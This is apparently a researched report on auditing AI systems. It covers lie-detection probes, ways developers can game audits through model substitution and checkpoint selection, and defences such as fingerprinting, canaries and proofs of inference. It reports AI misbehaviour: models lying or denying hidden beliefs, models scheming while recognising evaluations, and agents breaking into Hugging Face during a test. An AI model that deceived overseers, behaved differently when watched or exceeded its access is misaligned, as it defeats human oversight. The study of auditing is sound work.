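Other research suggests that probes trained on instructed lies often learn to detect obedience. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions truthfully as an ordinary assistant and falsely as characters such as a flat-earther. Most earlier probes separated the two sets of answers well, but they could have done so from the system prompt alone. When the researchers used the same character's prompt for both true and false answers, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another's from 0.901 to 0.328.

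They also asked models for sums with the answer in square brackets. The correct reply, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong reply, "[11]", followed it. Eight of the nine earlier probes they tested on Llama tended to rate the wrong but correctly formatted reply as more truthful. The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included instructions to give false answers, so that following instructions no longer went together with telling the truth. It scored 0.98 on the character test under either prompt. All these probes had access to activations, and the new one did better because of its training examples.

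### Liars' Bench

All the transcripts in Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection task come from Liars' Bench, a benchmark that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models, divided into seven datasets. A statement counts as a lie if the model believes it is false. The benchmark takes the model's belief to be what the model consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie.

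The strongest detector overall on Liars' Bench was a language model that read the transcript and needed no access to the tested model's internals. But it could not detect false denials of knowledge. If a model tells a locksmith, "I don't know how to open a lock without a key," the sentence is the same whether the model is lying or really doesn't know.

Access to activations doesn't by itself solve this. The benchmark's own probe, which read layer 20 of Llama's 80 layers, had an AUROC of 0.12 on false denials, meaning it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Al Zami and colleagues found that a probe trained the same way on the middle layer ranked them well. The choice of layer therefore matters much more for this kind of lie than for the instructed lies in Goyal and colleagues' main test. But even the middle-layer probe caught none of the lies when its threshold was set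 to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions.

A detector can also do well on false denials by recognizing denials rather than lies. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, and a rule that flags every denial scores 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared lies with honest replies that used exactly the same words.

To find a signal that doesn't depend on wording, the researchers gave each model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could. They wrote the same denials into its reply after every question, recorded the activations, and subtracted the average for one set of questions from the average for the other. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. The two sets of questions still differed in topic and form, so the direction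 may partly reflect those differences instead of the model's knowledge. The researchers ran the models remotely through NDIF, but an auditor could run the same test through any interface that returns activations and accepts prewritten replies.

Often the information is present, but a probe trained on other lies can't detect it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested Mistral on four of the datasets. A standard linear probe trained on other lies had an average AUROC of 0.47, slightly below chance. Probes trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half averaged 0.93. The 0.93 is an upper limit, because these probes could use anything that separated lies from honest replies in a dataset, including the wording. They also needed labelled examples of the type of lie they were meant to detect.

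### Probes compared with text and log-probabilities

A fair comparison would use a capable reader for the text-only case. One way to do this is to give the same monitor the transcript with and without a probe's scores and measure the improvement, called the black-to-white boost. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that access to internals has helped less than researchers hoped wherever the transcript is already enough to determine the answer. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, the study that proposed the measure found that deception probes with access to internals only "weakly outperform" black-box ones.

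*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared lie detectors with different levels of access to the model, using two kinds of lie. Some models lied because a prompt told or pressured them to. Others had learned through training to hide something, such as a belief that the user was female, and to deny it when asked. The table shows each detector's median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest replies it clears, so guessing scores 0.5.

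| Detector | Access | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the reply | Activations | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | Activations | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on answers to 50 unrelated questions | Log-probabilities | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Log-probabilities worked as well as activations for detecting prompted lies. When the researchers trained a version of the third detector on activations from the same 50 questions, its median accuracy across models was 0.76, compared with 0.81 for the original. For trained lies, activations retained some signal that log-probabilities did not, but only with the right follow-up question.

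A language model that read both the reply and the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. It scored this high partly because the researchers kept only lies in which the lying model's reasoning showed the hidden belief. An auditor whose interface leaves out the reasoning could not repeat the result.

Cooney and colleagues also found some wrong labels in the harm-pressure part of Liars' Bench, which includes the false denials. Wrong labels could explain some weak scores there, but random errors would pull an AUROC towards 0.5, so they would not explain a score of 0.12.

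Larger training sets seem to help probes generalise. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts covering many settings. In most settings, the transcript showed that a statement was false, so the researchers could use the same labels for any model. Some probes combined information from six layers and many tokens. In one test, two models denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one was telling the truth. The probe distinguished the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995, which no reader could do from the denials alone. In tests of AI agents, the best probes caught more unauthorised actions than monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning.

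Auditors don't always need activations to detect a false denial. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models with hidden goals. After each model denied its goal, they asked it, "Did you respond truthfully?" Their strongest type of activation probe had a median AUROC of 0.908, while comparing the model's log-probabilities for the admitting and denying answers gave 0.913. An auditor could make this comparison through any interface that returns log-probabilities for both answers, including the one the model didn't choose. On a different test, in which hints led models to change their answers, the probe had a clear advantage on some smaller models, but both methods were nearly perfect on most larger ones.

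### From ranking to catching lies

High AUROC scores can overstate how many lies an auditor would catch in practice. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an auditor who checks 10,000 honest replies has to investigate 100 false alarms, so a much higher rate is rarely practical. None of the six detectors that Al Zami and colleagues tested at the 1% rate caught half the lies on any of the four models.

*AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe that detects falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. The agents ran on Gemini, a closed model, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model that processed the same transcripts. Outside auditors could therefore use this method with text-only access. But because the probe uses GLM's representation of the transcript, it can't detect a lie that depends on information represented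 only in Gemini.

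## How audit evidence can be gamed, and how auditors check it

An auditor who works through a developer's interface relies on the replies and activations coming from the model the public uses, and on that model behaving in the audit as it does elsewhere. In the locksmith case, the developer could send the auditor's prompts to a more cautious model than its customers get. Even if the developer is honest, the model could refuse because the locksmith's story looks like a test. These problems need different checks, because proof that the activations come from the public model doesn't show whether that model is cautious only when it recognises a test.

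### Cases on record

Several of the best-documented cases come close to a developer secretly giving an auditor a different language model, though none is exactly that. In the clearest, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2025), Meta learned that Japanese regulators were searching its public Ad Library to see how many scam ads it contained. Meta's staff identified the most common search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. After a few months, they found none for four days in a row. The regulators' searches were then no longer a fair sample of the ads on Meta's platforms. Meta replied that the results were not misleading, because it had removed the ads from its platforms too.

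Some resellers have probably substituted other models for the ones they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and found that 187 research papers had used 17 of these services. They tested 24 endpoints from three services by fingerprinting, which compares a model's replies to chosen prompts with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a medical exam, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's interface and about 37% through the resellers. They caution that a fingerprint is evidence but not proof of which model is answering, and that poor performance can have causes other than substitution.

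A developer can also choose which version to submit. In 2025, Meta entered a customised version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where people vote on pairs of replies. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the rules allowed customised models and Meta had labelled this one "experimental", but nothing indicated that the results didn't apply to the freely available model. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer (The Decoder, 2025). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test many versions privately on the site and publish only the best score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

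The same selection can distort a safety audit. If an unsafe checkpoint has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer who tries ten such checkpoints has a 40% chance that at least one passes. The choice of layer can matter just as much, as it did for the Liars' Bench probe on false denials. A developer who saw the results for each layer before deciding which one to open to the auditor could largely determine the audit's findings without altering any data.

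### What a query-only audit cannot rule out

Altering a few answers can be enough to change an audit's result. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, consider an auditor who compares how often a classifier approves two groups of people. The classifier passes if the gap d between the approval rates is at most ε. Changing one answer moves the gap by at most 1/n, where n is the number of queries about the smaller group, so a provider has to change at least

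(|d| − ε)·n

answers. With 400 queries split evenly between the groups, the provider can hide an excess gap of 0.01 by changing two answers. If the smaller group accounts for only 40 of the queries, one is enough.

An auditor can't solve this problem by sending more queries through the same interface. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a platform that knows both the queries and the measure the auditor will calculate. For an audit to be useful, some set of answers must pass, since otherwise every platform would fail, and the platform can return that set. The auditor has nothing to compare the answers with, so the audit tests the interface and not the system behind it.

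An auditor could also check whether the platform's answers look plausible, for example by comparing them with a labelled dataset. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) shows that this check fails if the platform knows what the auditor expects. The platform can then choose answers that are both fair and plausible. Such answers must exist, because otherwise no honest platform could pass. A public benchmark therefore gives no protection in this setting, but a private dataset can. The theorem covers the worst case, in which the platform sees all the queries at once and can tell that they come from an auditor.

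The same argument applies to activations. If a developer runs the auditor's prompts on a substitute model, the substitute's activations will be fully consistent with its replies, and every probe and steering experiment will work as usual, but the results will describe the wrong model. To detect the substitution, the auditor needs evidence from outside the audit interface.

### Testing whether two interfaces serve the same model

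The simplest outside source is an ordinary customer account. An auditor could send the locksmith's conversation through both the audit interface and the public one and compare how often the model refuses. The auditor would need about 350 replies from each interface to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 60% and 70%.

More general tests compare the text itself, for example by counting how often two replies have the same token in the same position. If replies from the two interfaces match less often than replies from a single interface do, the models or their settings probably differ. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried to detect models whose weights the provider had rounded to save memory. For the smaller models, the token-matching test succeeded less than 20% of the time. Trained text classifiers did no better than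 guessing (48.7% to 51.7% accuracy). Such rounding changes a model only slightly, so these failures matter less for a safety audit than failing to detect a different model would.

Honest providers also run the same model with different settings, and a test that ignores this will raise false alarms. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test designed for this problem. The auditor runs the claimed model on a separate computer and calculates how surprising each reply is:

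z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

Here s_t is the negative log-probability that the claimed model gives to token t, H_t is its expected value if that model wrote the reply, and σ_t² is its variance. A provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor first adjusts a single temperature to bring their average close to zero. Replies from another model tend to stand out individually, so the auditor then counts the replies whose z is still above 3.

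On 26 endpoints that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip. The table shows how often the test caught a provider that replaced Qwen3.8-27B with another model in 10% of its replies.

| Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
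| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

The zero shows that detection depends on both the substitute model and how the provider runs it. Still, two earlier tests, including the one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), did worse. When the researchers adapted both tests to allow for the same range of honest settings, neither caught any of the 10% substitutions they tried on short replies.

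*API-TAIL*'s test requires the weights of the claimed model. Auditors can use it on an open model that another company hosts, but an outside auditor of a closed model would have to ask the developer or a trusted laboratory to calculate the scores. The low-rank output signatures that Finlayson and colleagues proposed don't require the weights, but they do require log-probabilities for thousands of tokens. They also depend only on the output matrix, so two models that share this matrix but differ in earlier layers would have the same signature. Goyal and colleagues' detector for swapped responses requires labelled examples of the cheating it is meant to find.

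A pass also applies only to the prompts the auditor sent, at the time of the test. Zhang and colleagues make this point about the resellers, which could change the model behind an endpoint at any time.

### Hidden queries and public traffic

The auditor may not be able to send identical inputs to both interfaces. A bank's audit interface, for example, might accept an applicant's gender as an input, while its public website asks only for a name. In their 2023 paper, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that an imperfect match between the two can still be useful. They used first names to guess gender, which was right 94.2% of the time. If the match has accuracy p and the platform has altered a share γ of the relevant answers, the expected share of mismatches is

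γ·p + (1 − γ)·(1 − p)

With 127 comparisons, the auditor should expect about 7 mismatches from an honest platform and about 19 from one that alters a tenth of its answers. In a simulation on census data, the researchers detected manipulation 70% of the time with 127 comparisons out of a budget of 750 queries. The accuracy p must come from an independent source, because a platform that supplies the estimate can pass off its alterations as ordinary errors in the match.

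According to the same paper, researchers who made this kind of comparison during the 2024 European Parliament elections found significant differences between the data from TikTok's official research interface and what its public interface showed.

An auditor can also hide which answers it checks. Godinot and colleagues propose that the auditor and provider agree on a large set of candidate queries. The provider answers all of them and publishes a commitment, a short cryptographic code that ties it to those answers. The auditor then retrieves a random sample through private information retrieval, a method that prevents the provider from learning which answers the auditor looked up. Each lookup took 28 milliseconds and transferred about 290 KiB for a 128 MiB database, and took 3.6 seconds for an 8 GiB database. The provider's main extra work is answering the larger set of queries.

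The auditor includes some canaries, queries whose true answers are already known, perhaps from the public interface. If the provider changes m of n answers, the chance that at least one of k canaries exposes it is

1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k

where q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a canary. With q at 0.8, five canaries would expose two changes among 400 answers only about 2% of the time. Hiding the sample helps because the provider has to alter answers throughout the candidate set, and has to alter extra ones in case the random sample turns out badly. In the researchers' experiments, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. It remained very low on a dataset where the smaller group made up only 8% of the queries, even with 50 canaries.

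These results assume a provider that wants to be fairly sure of passing. A provider willing to accept a 50% chance of failing could reduce the gap in the candidate set to just the permitted level. It would then alter about the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and the canaries would catch it no more often. The commitment also doesn't show that the answers came from the public model, which can be tested only with canaries from the public interface.

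Repeating a query is a weaker check. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) analyses platforms that must always give the same answer to the same query, so any contradiction would expose manipulation. But a language model samples its tokens at random and may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. The auditor therefore has to compare refusal rates over many repetitions, and a long run of identical prompts may reveal that the sender is an auditor.

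### Proving which model produced the activations

None of these comparisons directly covers activations, because public interfaces don't return them. An auditor who reads the layer 40 activation vector at the word "locksmith" can compare the model's reply with the public model's, but has no public copy of the vector to compare. The developer would have to prove that the vector came from a particular set of weights.

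Such a proof starts with a commitment to the model, such as a hash of the weights, a short code that is practically certain to change if anyone alters them. A developer that publishes the hash before the audit can't later switch to another checkpoint undetected. But the hash doesn't show that customers get the same model, or that the developer didn't test ten checkpoints and commit to the most favourable one. The auditor could leave less room for picking favourable results by also fixing the layers, prompts and scoring rules in advance, as Liu and Yang did with the scoring rules for their stroke audit.

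Trusted hardware can show that a server uses the committed weights. The processor runs the model in a protected area and signs a statement of which program and weights it loaded. Cai and colleagues consider this promising because it slows the model down much less than full cryptographic proofs do, but the provider has to adopt suitable hardware, and the auditor has to trust its manufacturer. The signed statement applies only to the machine that produced it, so the developer would need to provide the same evidence for the servers its customers use.

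A full cryptographic proof needs no trusted hardware but takes far too long. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports that zkLLM, a leading system, takes 986 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a reply of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days to prove.

TOPLOC, their own method, compares activations instead. Two honest runs on different graphics chips give slightly different activations, so exact hashes would not match. The largest numbers in a vector are the most stable, so every 32 tokens the provider records the 128 largest in the last hidden state, which takes 258 bytes. Someone with the weights then runs the model on the finished text and compares the results. The main measure is how many of the 128 numbers differ in order of magnitude, and the researchers set the limit at 38. Honest runs on different hardware and software differed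 in at most 28, while runs with an altered system prompt differed in at least 67. In their tests, the method made no errors in detecting a different model, prompt or numerical precision. They warn that slight retraining and minor changes to the prompt are much harder to detect, and the method doesn't check how the provider chose each token.

Having to rerun the model is a serious drawback when auditing a closed model. *VeriLLM* (2025) points out that this requirement brings back a trusted third party. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes an alternative in which the provider commits to its activations and the verifier checks selected parts without running the whole model.

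Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, give a detailed protocol of this kind:

1. The developer commits to the weights in advance.
2. For each query, the server returns the output and a commitment to every activation it computed.
3. The auditor picks a random path through the network, from one output neuron back to the input.
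4. The server reveals the activations and weights needed to recalculate each neuron on the path.
5. The auditor checks that these values match the commitments and recalculates each neuron.

The auditor never holds the full weights. The commitment covers every layer's activations, so the auditor could also ask the server to reveal the vector at "locksmith" and check that it matches the commitment.

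The table compares the costs. The measurements come from different machines and models, so only the large differences mean much.

| Method | Provider's extra time | Size of the proof | Time to check | What the checker needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds | A commitment to the weights |
| Anchuri and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 6 milliseconds | 3.4 MB | 12 milliseconds | A commitment to the weights |
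| TOPLOC, 13 billion parameters | 0.26 milliseconds per token | 8 bytes per token | 81 milliseconds | The weights |

The protocol is fast because it checks only a sample of the computation. In the researchers' experiments, it distinguished Llama-2-7B from its chat version on every path they tested. They tried several ways of forging activations and none succeeded, but they note that stronger attacks may exist. If a server changed one value in a layer of 4,096, a random path would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of crossing it, so an auditor would need about 12,000 paths to be 95% sure of catching the change.

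Checking 12,000 paths would conflict with the developer's reason for withholding the weights. Based on the proof sizes in the paper, each path reveals roughly 790,000 weights, so the total, counting repeats, would exceed the model's 7 billion. Anchuri and colleagues suggest adding a cryptographic layer that proves the values on a path are correct without revealing them, but they have not built it.

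Even a complete proof would show only that certain weights turned a certain input into a certain output. It would not show that the developer serves those weights to the public, and it would not protect against a dishonest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that such proofs assume the auditor's inputs are the model's real answers, and studies platforms that collude with an auditor to falsify those inputs.

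### When the model behaves differently under test

All these checks could succeed and the audit could still mislead, because the genuine public model may behave differently when it is being tested. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that acts safely except on certain trigger inputs, which make up a share ε of the auditor's prompts and a larger share δ of prompts in real use. To have a probability of at least 1 − η of seeing one trigger, an auditor who samples prompts at random needs

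ln(1/η)/ε

of them. If one test prompt in 10,000 is a trigger, that is about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance.

With m prompts, the auditor's estimate of the risk in real use has a worst-case average error of at least

(δ·L/4)·(1 − ε)^m

where L is how much more harm the model does on triggers than on other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, if half of all real prompts are triggers and L is 1, an auditor who sends 1,000 prompts can't guarantee an average error below about 0.11. The reason is that a safe model and an unsafe one would usually give the same answers throughout such an audit.

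Srivastava also considers auditors who choose each prompt in light of earlier replies. The guaranteed error is then at most ε/4, which is negligible when triggers are rare. To construct triggers that are common in real use but that an auditor can't find, Srivastava needs a cryptographic assumption, under which real use involves a secret key the auditor lacks. This shows that such a model could exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one. In practice, a model may recognise tests by their style, and an auditor can respond by making the tests more realistic.

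Another of Srivastava's theorems covers auditors who can look inside the model. They need at most

(18/(γ²·r²))·ln(12/η)

samples to estimate the real risk to within r, where γ measures the quality of the probe that detects triggers. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both triggers and other inputs, γ is 0.8. The auditor then needs about 62,000 samples to get within 0.05 with 95% confidence. But these auditors may also sample inputs from real use, which the text-only auditors in the other theorems can't do. The theorems therefore don't show how much of the advantage comes from the model's internals.

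Current models can tell tests from real use better than chance, but imperfectly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the closed models, each company's newest scored higher than its older ones, so later models may do better still. On an earlier benchmark, Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

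The scores depend partly on how researchers measure them. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model in the real-use transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the judgements. Every judge tended to find conversations with Claude more realistic than those with GPT or Gemini. The wording of the question also mattered, and a fixed set of questions lowered some models' scores by up to 0.08. These biases can change which model ranks higher, but they are too small to explain why all 12 models scored well above chance.

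A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted or act on it. Its written reasoning gives some evidence of whether it does. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, but they may still have noticed them. Even written reasoning may omit the suspicion, particularly if training accidentally penalised that reasoning.

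Activation studies have found evidence that models can recognise a test without saying so in their text. Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B could distinguish tests from real use, and Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that this signal changed predictably with model size in four families of open models. In the blackmail test described earlier, Anthropic's translations of Claude's activations suggested that Claude was suspicious even in runs where it wrote nothing about it. The probe results are weaker evidence than the translations, because the probes may be detecting only the recognisable style of benchmark prompts.

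Access to a model's internals can also show whether recognising a test affects its behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several studies, including Anthropic's tests of its own models, in which strengthening or removing directions associated with evaluation awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour. Rewriting prompts to look less like tests can't isolate this effect. In the locksmith case, if removing such a direction lowered the refusal rate much more than random edits did, the original audit probably overstated how cautious the model is with real users. However, developers can train models in ways that make activation monitors fail, so evidence from a model's internals can also be gamed.

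## What access current rules and agreements grant

Most of these checks need the developer's cooperation. An auditor can compare the audit interface with an ordinary customer account, but can't edit activations or check a vector against a commitment unless a law, standard or contract gets the developer to allow it. Existing rules and agreements differ in who gets access, which model versions they cover, what level of access they grant, how long it lasts, and what the auditor may publish.

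### European rules

The EU's AI Act grants the strongest power of access on paper, but it grants it to a regulator. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 lets the Commission request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API (an interface for programs) that returns only text would satisfy the first part of that wording. The rest is broad enough to cover an interface that returns activations, and perhaps the weights themselves, although the article names neither. A developer that doesn't provide the access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

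The Commission can use its Article 92 power when a developer's documents are not enough to determine whether it is complying with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks. Each request sets a deadline for granting access. The Act leaves the other arrangements, including how the Commission selects its experts, to implementing rules. The Act also binds those experts to confidentiality, so they have no general right to publish what they find. Article 92 gives no access to auditors whom the Commission has not appointed.

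The Act also exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market. The Commission may therefore have no authority over a version that a developer uses only inside the company, even if that version is more capable than any model on sale.

Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time to work. Access can count as appropriate if it follows "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code leaves open what these phrases mean in practice, and propose matching them to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. A developer that offered a week of text-only queries might call that best practice, since it is close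 to what evaluators have usually received.

### AEF-1 and the American rules

AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. As quoted by Charnock and colleagues, it calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". "Sufficient" is more useful than "appropriate" because it ties the access to the claim. Text-only access is sufficient to measure how often a model refuses locksmiths who contradict themselves, but not to show that the model represents such a locksmith as a liar. To show that this representation causes the refusal, the auditor would need to change activations. A developer and an evaluator may still disagree about what access is sufficient for a given claim.

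California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives outside auditors no access. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer could apparently comply by reporting very little involvement. The law lets developers redact these documents to protect trade secrets, among other things, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years.

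A June 2026 federal executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The government has published little about how the framework works, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. It is therefore unclear whether government testers get anything beyond text outputs, or whether they may publish their results.

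Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also made a looser pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Nearly all the detail about access is in the agreements individual companies have since made with evaluators.

### A week of queries and a contract

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a model through an interface shortly before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists how long some of these tests lasted. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week and had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

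These tests could still involve versions that customers never see. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had access to two unreleased checkpoints (versions saved during training) of GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's filters for biological content turned off. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes similar access for GPT-5. Some groups tested GPT-5 with and without its safeguards, and several could read its written reasoning, which OpenAI says helped them spot scheming and deliberate underperformance.

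The same post includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with these testers, which required them to submit their work for "review and approval in writing" before publishing it. Anything they produced using an unreleased model was confidential, as were the terms of the contract. An evaluator who thought the access too narrow could therefore have needed OpenAI's permission to tell anyone how narrow it was. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and listed several reports published after such reviews.

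In early 2026, METR tried assessing companies instead of single releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public information could appear in the public report.

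### Six days on the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Three METR researchers investigated in August. They had six days and could not query the main model involved, so they lacked even the most basic form of access to it. They instead had a record of what the agents had done. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that METR read thousands of logs and worked on laptops supplied by the company.

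Unlike queries, logs show how the agents behaved when no auditor was prompting them. This reduces the worry that the model behaved differently because it was being audited, but doesn't remove it, since the agents knew they were in some kind of evaluation.

METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Without access to the model, the researchers couldn't test this by editing the prompt and running it again, as Karvonen and colleagues did with the randomNum error. With access, they could, for example, have removed every mention of scoring to see whether the agents still attacked. The agents' written reasoning may well have stated their motive correctly, but METR had only text as evidence.

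### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside auditors inside the leading AI companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the idea. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The month before, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had recommended this kind of arrangement, called an embedded assessment, in which evaluators work inside the developer.

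Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, desks in its offices and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues. It doesn't pay METR, which accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's models, with less access and more limited rights to publish.

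Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures as examples. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

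The last of those categories creates a problem for an audit of internal representations. An auditor who reports that a lie probe works on layer 40 of 80, or gives the width of the residual stream, is publishing information about the architecture. The auditor could probably report the probe's score without the layer, but then other researchers could not easily check or repeat the work.

The first large result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the METR team at the company did the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees between 12 August and 29 October. That is roughly 140 working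 days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

Those sources don't include a model's activations, which the question didn't require. It is unclear whether METR could read activations. Some Anthropic researchers can, as the blackmail test showed. If the risk assessment teams have the same tools, METR may have them too.

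### What Anthropic redacted

METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but it wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic told METR it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

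Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report on the most detailed embedded assessment so far. That right was much broader than the categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. METR started the work in August, so the two may have agreed on the terms before the announcement.

The redactions matter more because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check how METR chose between them. METR's statement about the redactions is still useful, and an evaluator might not have been free to make it under the contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025.

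A committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions in late November. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information, again because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The argument about speeding up competitors has some force for a report on how to do AI research faster, but it would be weaker for a finding such as that a model conceals what it believes about its users.

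Other critics object to the arrangement itself. IT之家 reports concerns that evaluators inside a company will have conflicts of interest, as auditors in other industries have had, and calls for stronger government regulation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Embedded work is hard to repeat because the next team would need the same access.

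### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI set out its own principles for safety assessments on 22 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wanted assessors to test its safeguards with "grey box access", a term with no agreed meaning. Under the principles, companies would get time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and could ask for redactions.

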